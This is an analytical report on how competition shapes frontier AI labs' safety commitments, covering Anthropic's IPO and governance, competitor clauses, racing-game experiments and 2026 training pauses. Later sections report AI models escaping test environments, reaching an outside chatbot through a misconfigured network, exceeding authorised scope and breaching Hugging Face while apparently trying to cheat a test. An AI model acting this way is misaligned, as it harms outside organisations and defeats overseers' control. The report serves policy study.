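The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what happens when a lab's models disappoint. According to Mowshowitz, people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models but were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, but its published totals imply growth of about 140% the quarter before. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a source who said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after Astra's launch and that its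 revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year.

The slowdown may have had other causes. Mowshowitz mentions problems with data retention and claims that demand is weaker at that time of year. OpenAI only began releasing Astra in September, so Astra's release cannot explain much of the slowdown in July and August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, still more than OpenAI's reported rate. A few months with less popular models may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but it kept its existing business.

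A lead can disappear within months. Claude Code, a programming tool, took off late in 2025 and helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. By the next autumn, OpenAI's growth was accelerating again. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had delayed its November flagship model by a month, it would have been selling an old model while its two rivals sold new ones.

Labs also hope for a much longer lead through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If the first lab to automate its research can pull away from the others, a month's delay could lose a lab far more than a month's sales.

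According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also tells investors that now that AI contributes to its research, progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. So the company sees automated research both as necessary to keep up and as a reason its safeguards might fail.

### Shareholders

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total, in Anthropic's initial public offering, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. Nearly all of the money went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The prospectus also included plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

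In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lab takes fewer risks if it also gains when a rival wins. Google's and Microsoft's shares in Anthropic should have this effect, but probably only a small one, because the whole private sale amounts to less than 2% of a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

Investors react quickly to signs of slower growth. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion, The Paypers reports. Investors revalue a listed company every trading day. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times.

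Anthropic tells investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In a draft of the prospectus, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and noted that it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and talent. It gave no figure for its safety spending, but Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. Gan's model assumes that labs use 5% of all their computing power for safety research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research computing power only, so safety's share of the total is probably lower.

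Companies commonly list many risks when they go public, as finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that has warned its investors is also harder to sue, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't mean that the company expects the danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its capability gains unless the rest of the industry does too.

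Shareholders have some reason to want safety. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. An investor in Anthropic should therefore want OpenAI to be careful too. But Anthropic can only pay for its own precautions, and some of the benefit from them goes to its competitors.

### Founders and employees

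Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, a little over 1% of the roughly 1.7 billion shares listed for them in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei still has about $20 billion in the company, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $2 billion. The listing should also make thousands of current and former employees millionaires, at least on paper.

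Shares give staff a reason to want growth, but they also give them something to lose in a disaster. A founder who already has billions may not care much about having more. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter asking for a way to slow frontier AI development, although many of them presumably own shares in their companies.

Employees can also leave. According to WGCU, Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI until they became concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. Their concern deserves attention because they had seen the lab from the inside, but it is testimony about one company several years ago, not a measurement of its safety. The founders also went on to start a rival firm, which added another competitor to the race, whatever they intended.

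Those who stay can have mixed motives too. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News. His forecast is worth hearing because he has access to models that outsiders haven't seen. But he also runs a company that was about to sell shares, and investors can take such a warning as a sign that its models are powerful.

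### Governments

Governments reward speed when they treat AI leadership as a national interest. Bessent argued that the United States cannot pause because China won't. If officials believe this, an American lab can expect little support for slowing down. A lab can also suffer if it falls out with its government. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risk factors.

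A national lead in AI may bring less security than officials hope, because attackers can use the leading country's own products. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 targets around the world. A few of the attacks succeeded, according to NDTV Profit.

A government's influence on a particular release is harder to trace than that of customers. A lab can see the loss of a customer in its revenue, but it may work faster to please officials without being ordered to.

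### What corporate structures can block

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission. That mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This structure allows directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

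Anthropic also divides its shares into five classes, which NDTV Profit describes.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a shared company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Other employees | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | No general vote |
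| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |

The trust's members are supposed to be independent and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The directors they chose have held a majority of the board seats since April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders. Public investors can vote but can't outvote the founders, though the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes them as having no voice in how the company is run. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that the structure also makes it harder to force through a merger or remove directors by a shareholder vote. If the founders want to delay a model, angry investors can sell their shares and push the price down, but they can't replace the board.

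The structure gives much less protection if the founders want to hurry. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or stop a training run. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the check would be weakest when both want to go faster. He thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

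*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic, considers who or what could block the company's next training run. It rules out the company's scaling policy, its customers, the partners who finance its computing and its public shareholders. That leaves the trust, and the commentary says whether the trust could block the run depends on the details of the prospectus.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under a 2025 reorganisation, its nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation matters more to investors than OpenAI's foundation does.

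OpenAI's history shows that a board can have a formal power and be unable to use it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but a board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would face the same problem if the staff disagreed.

Even a trust or foundation with full control could stop only its own lab. Customers could still move to a competitor, and a competitor could still train the model the lab had refused to train.

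### Racing games with people and language models

A lab's accounts show what it earned, but not what its managers would have done under other incentives. Experiments can vary the incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a two-player race game online, each in the role of a company developing a technology. The game has four main rules.

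- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.
- Two Safe players earn 1 each in a round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race has at least five rounds and an unpredictable end. It lasts nine rounds on average.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players share it. But a winner or tied player may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

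The table shows what a player can expect over an average race if neither player ever changes their choice.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does. With 60% or 90%, a player limited to these two strategies does best by copying the other player, as in the assurance game. Real participants could change their choice every round, which makes the game more complicated.

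Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. People often chose Unsafe even with a maximum risk of 90%, although two consistently Safe players receive almost nine times as much in the table as two consistently Unsafe ones.

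When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players responded to each other. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would now choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

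These patterns don't prove that an opponent's choice causes a participant's next one, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one, which is the main question about competition.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI language models and added versions with three to five players. They tested whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some could recite the rules but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Relabelling the possible answers could change what a model did later, even though the game had not changed.

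The seven models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but reacted differently to their opponents or to their position in the race. Adding players had no consistent effect. It also changed the payoffs, so comparing two-player and five-player races can't isolate the effect of the number of players. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 per round in a five-player race. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The results are a poor guide to how people behave, let alone companies.

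The experiment with people is more relevant to labs, but it leaves out a lot. A setback in the game harms only the player who took the risk, so companies that can pass harm on to others might be less careful than the participants. On the other hand, the participants had no reputation to protect and no safety staff to argue with them.

Participants also saw their opponent's last choice, accumulated risk and progress after every round. A lab can see that a rival has released a model, but often can't see how carefully the rival tested it. If labs respond to each other as the participants did, a lab could mistake a fast, careful competitor for a careless one and cut its own tests.

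## What happens to a lab's own safety commitments under competition

Labs have tried to protect their precautions from commercial pressure by publishing safety frameworks, policies that commit them in advance to particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the twelve is Chinese.

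When a lab commits to precautions early, it does not yet know which release they will delay or which rival will gain from the delay. The commitment matters only if the lab keeps it after finding out.

### From a threshold to a decision

A typical framework has five parts.

1. The lab sets a threshold, a capability that would be dangerous without extra protection. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity is called Critical. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
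2. The lab tests whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, the lab must add safeguards, such as filters against dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, or better protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters).
4. Somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
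5. Somebody can change the text. At Anthropic, the same two people propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

A determined lab could get around any of these parts, but the tests and the right to amend give it the most discretion. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been crossed, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. When a test depends this much on judgment, a lab in a hurry can reach the conclusion it wants without lying.

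Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes are small, and some follow a failure to comply. In the framework's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, because Anthropic thought the short deadline encouraged rushed tests. Anthropic may well be right, but the change also shows that a lab can respond to a breach by loosening the rule.

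Outsiders have little say in these commitments. Anthropic promises to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but the reviewers will not judge whether the results were safe. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google's April 2026 version of the framework is better overall than the previous one but still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

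### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In a passage from its first framework quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk.

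On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that dropped this pledge. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of July 8, gives a reason close to the argument from competition. Anthropic's reasoning is that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

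The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, but says it cannot commit to that standard alone. Under the stricter standard, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably take something like the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

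*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Customers and the public were no less protected on February 25 than the day before, but they lost a promise about what Anthropic would do with later, more dangerous models.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. But he credits Anthropic for breaking the commitment openly rather than silently or just before a release. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It could always do that, though, and the old pledge was meant to take away its option not to pause.

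### What each lab has written about its rivals

A competitor clause lets a lab relax or drop a safeguard if rivals don't match it. The three leading American labs have all written provisions like this, but the provisions work differently.

Under the clause OpenAI added in April 2025, it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

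Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version Google DeepMind published in April, states that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This wording is broader than OpenAI's. Google's reason is that some safeguards do society much less good unless everyone applies them. For example, a secure lab can't keep a dangerous capability from criminals if they can steal an equivalent model from another lab.

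Anthropic's provisions mostly concern what it calls highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees AI progress roughly double in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

| Lab | Condition | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, within four limits |
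| Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own protocols |
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All rivals with highly capable models can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Must match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
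| Anthropic | A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's clause lets it relax a high standard, while Anthropic starts with a lower standard and promises to raise it. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that the lower standard doesn't depend on what other labs do.

But Anthropic has not promised to delay in the case that matters most here. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to produce highly capable models, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies, because it is not clearly in the lead and not every rival is careful. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this. In an assurance game, its two promises amount to holding back when everybody else does, or when nobody else is close enough to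 take advantage.

Each lab also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It can also redefine the conditions. In July it clarified that a model would not count as highly capable merely because AI had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. If other causes slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate the same, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been hard to define. Its reasoning is defensible, but the change narrows the circumstances in which its promises to delay would apply.

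Anthropic has one useful check on the argument that it can proceed with a risky model because other labs' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in its decision, Anthropic must publish a comparison with those labs and get explicit approval from both the board and the trust, which usually has no direct say in decisions to proceed. The check depends on someone at Anthropic first acknowledging that the argument plays a major role.

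### What OpenAI changed after August

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's reason was that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The timing is delicate because a lab can raise a threshold just as its best model is about to cross it.

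OpenAI did not do that with its next model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it paused any work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final assessment. On September 1, it classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and two days later it began releasing the model with extra safeguards. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI worked, although it delayed the release by weeks at most.

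On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

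By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring all internal uses of these models that involve tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

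So OpenAI's practices became stricter. But neither the guidelines nor the November document replaced the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 clause about rivals still appears to be in force. If a competitor released something reckless, OpenAI could cite that clause to relax its stricter practices.

A lab would still have to obey the law, whatever happened to its own safety commitments. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California and the European Union. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California's law, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that labs may keep one policy for the regulator and another that they actually use.

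### Whether a lone pause would help

The argument for competitor clauses is that a lab that pauses alone lets less careful developers take the lead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives a hypothetical example in which a lab thinks there's an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then double the lab's estimate of the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%.

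This argument is good if the lab's estimates are right, but its rivals can make the same argument. If two labs each think they would succeed with 80% probability and the other with 60%, both carry on, and at least one of them must be wrong about which is safer. Nearly everyone who runs a frontier lab believes, or at least says, that AI is safer with their lab than it would be with another.

The argument also concerns stopping for good, or for long enough that a rival takes the lead. A lab that is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks is still ahead afterwards, though its lead is smaller and the pause may encourage its rival to speed up. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a pledge to pause for no longer than the lead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead follows roughly this logic, but applies only to highly capable models.

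If one lab pauses, its rivals may not take full advantage. In Gan's model, when one lab slowed down, the others slowed somewhat too, and the risk fell. The first lab did not stop completely, but the result shows that one lab's restraint could help even in a race.

Safety commitments with competitor clauses can still bind labs when every lab has such a clause, though critics object that they can't. If every lab promises to keep its safeguards as long as the others do, and all of them start with good safeguards, none has grounds to relax first. But one careless lab can trigger all the clauses at once.

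Suppose four labs' safeguards score 8, 8, 7 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the first three labs have made unconditional commitments, their scores stay the same. If their commitments instead include a clause that allows any safeguards more protective than the least careful rival's, all three may drop to just above 3 without breaking their word. Labs are also most likely to use such a clause when a dangerous system has just come out, when the remaining safeguards may be most needed.

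OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit such a slide, but how much depends on the kind of risk. If a careless lab already sells a model that will help anyone build a weapon, an attacker can use that model, so a second lab's filter prevents little extra harm. But a second model that might escape human control adds another chance of disaster, however bad the first one is. A lab may therefore have a reasonable argument for relaxing its safeguards against misuse, but mostly not for relaxing those against losing control.

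Amodei offers a different assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out in time. The promise also includes no threshold or test, so nobody else could tell when Anthropic should stop.

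### What the labs held back in 2026

Labs gave up time or revenue for safety several times in the second half of 2026, so competition does not overwhelm every precaution.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's first pause, in August, to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until August 28, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

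The second pause began on September 20. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an AI agent working on a search task in training found a way through a badly configured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

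OpenAI seems to have missed its own standard here. In August it had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The written rule did not lead to a prompt stop, even though the lab had just suffered a major incident. OpenAI has since built a central control that it says can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This solves the technical half of the problem, but someone still has to give the order.

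OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. It released a new flagship in mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

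Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic's later delay is more unusual. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The delay was mainly meant to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic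 would extend the delay if needed. Amodei also announced a trial of a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses new frontier models in its own capability research.

Meta has said less about its delay. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's postponement of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

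Rivals kept releasing models during these pauses. xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to 9to5Mac. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before that pause ended, according to 9to5Google.

| Restraint | Trigger | Length | What continued | What outsiders could confirm | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
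|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face incident; Astra possibly Critical | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and evaluations | The incident, but not the pause | Grok 4.6 around the same time |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | Work outside the most capable models | Little beyond OpenAI's own account | Claude Opus 5.5; Gemini 4 Argon announced |
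| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Beyond the planned October date | Sales of GPT-6 Astra; a new flagship in November | That the model did not appear in October, but not the test results | New flagships from Anthropic and Google in November |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Came after breaches during tests | Several weeks | Other training; Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 | Little beyond Anthropic's own account | Grok 4.6; Meta's Muse Glimmer |
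| Anthropic delays pretraining | None; a higher standard for the next model | At least six weeks | Sales; Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November | Possibly the delay, through embedded evaluators | New flagships from OpenAI and Google in November |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not stated | Probably other models | Little beyond Meta's own account | Unclear without dates |

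### How much the pauses prove

Three of the six cases came after an AI system had already entered systems it should not have, though one of these, OpenAI's August pause, was also partly a precaution because of the evidence about Astra. Two others came before any known harm: OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in tests, and Anthropic delayed one that it had not yet begun to train. Meta has not said enough about its delay to place it in either group.

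OpenAI's pause just after its models hacked another company is weaker evidence of a lab's willingness to hold back than Anthropic's pretraining delay. OpenAI faced investigations and bad publicity if it carried on as before, and any firm might stop in those circumstances, as an airline grounds its planes after a crash. Anthropic had no public embarrassment to recover from at the time and could have started pretraining on schedule without anybody noticing.

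For the same reason, outsiders cannot easily check that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use the time and computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check this, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

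In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) also mentions three cynical explanations for the August pauses: labs wanted to shut out competitors, needed to control their spending before going public, or had run out of computing power. He says they may also just not have liked what they were seeing. Outside investigators, including METR, published reports on the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI at least had a genuine reason to pause in August, though a shortage of computing power could have made the decision easier.

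Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If we assume a typical lead of three months, the pauses compare with it as follows.

| Pause | Days | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 | 12% | 6% |
| OpenAI, August | 14 | 15% | 8% |
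| Anthropic, pretraining | 42 or more | 46% or more | 23% or more |

These are upper limits on the ground lost, at least for the minimum lengths in the table. A lab that stops one kind of training can use the time for other research, and faster later stages may make up some of the delay to the final model. Even so, Anthropic may have risked about half of a typical lead over an American rival. It risked a much smaller share of its lead over Chinese developers.

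Anthropic may also have lost less ground by delaying than it seems. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and he suspects that Chinese labs were falling behind because it had become harder for them to copy American models by training on their outputs. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down when its closest rivals had already slowed for other reasons. A lab in an assurance game would do that, but it might not slow down if a rival were just behind it and moving at full speed.

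The frameworks explain only part of this restraint. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold contributed to its August pause, but Anthropic's policy did not require its six-week delay, which came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause. A lab can evidently be more careful than its written commitments require, but neither rivals nor the public can count on care it never promised. All the pauses of known length were also shorter than a typical lead, so none of them shows whether a lab would hold back long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

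## Why careful labs do not make the whole field safe

Several labs have delayed models or paused training for safety reasons. How much this care protects everyone else depends on how the labs' separate risks combine.

### Adding up the risk

In an example with invented numbers, three labs are each building a system that could cause a disaster. Two are careful and each have a 1% chance of causing one, and the third has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three labs avoid disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 88.2%, which leaves an 11.8% chance of at least one disaster. For any number of labs, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*), where *p* is each lab's risk and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the labs.

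| Change | Each careful lab | Each careless lab | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Careful labs cut their risk tenfold | 0.1% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Careful labs eliminate their risk | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Careless lab halves its risk | 1% | 5% | 6.9% |
| A second careless lab joins | 1% | 10% | 20.6% |

Removing a percentage point of risk helps about as much at one lab as at another. But the careful labs together have only two points left to remove, and removing them is probably hard because these labs have already taken the easy precautions.

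Real labs use similar methods and tests, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, any flaw that causes a disaster at a careful lab also causes one at the careless lab, and the total risk is 10%. Cutting the careful labs' risk tenfold then makes no difference to the total, while halving the careless lab's risk lowers it to 5%. At the other extreme, no two labs ever fail together, and the total is 12%.

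Correlation between labs' failures matters more when the labs are alike. Five labs with a 2% risk each have a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster if their failures are independent, but only 2% if they always fail together. But correlated failures are worse if the world relies on one lab's safe system to contain another's dangerous one. In the example with three labs, the chance that all of them fail is 0.001% if their failures are independent and 1% if the careful labs fail only alongside the careless one.

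### The breach of Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a case of one lab's failure harming an outsider. OpenAI's models escaped while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, so caution about releasing models would not have prevented the breach.

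Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

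OpenAI's customers were unaffected, though the company paid for a large repair effort and lost research time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models got into other companies' systems.

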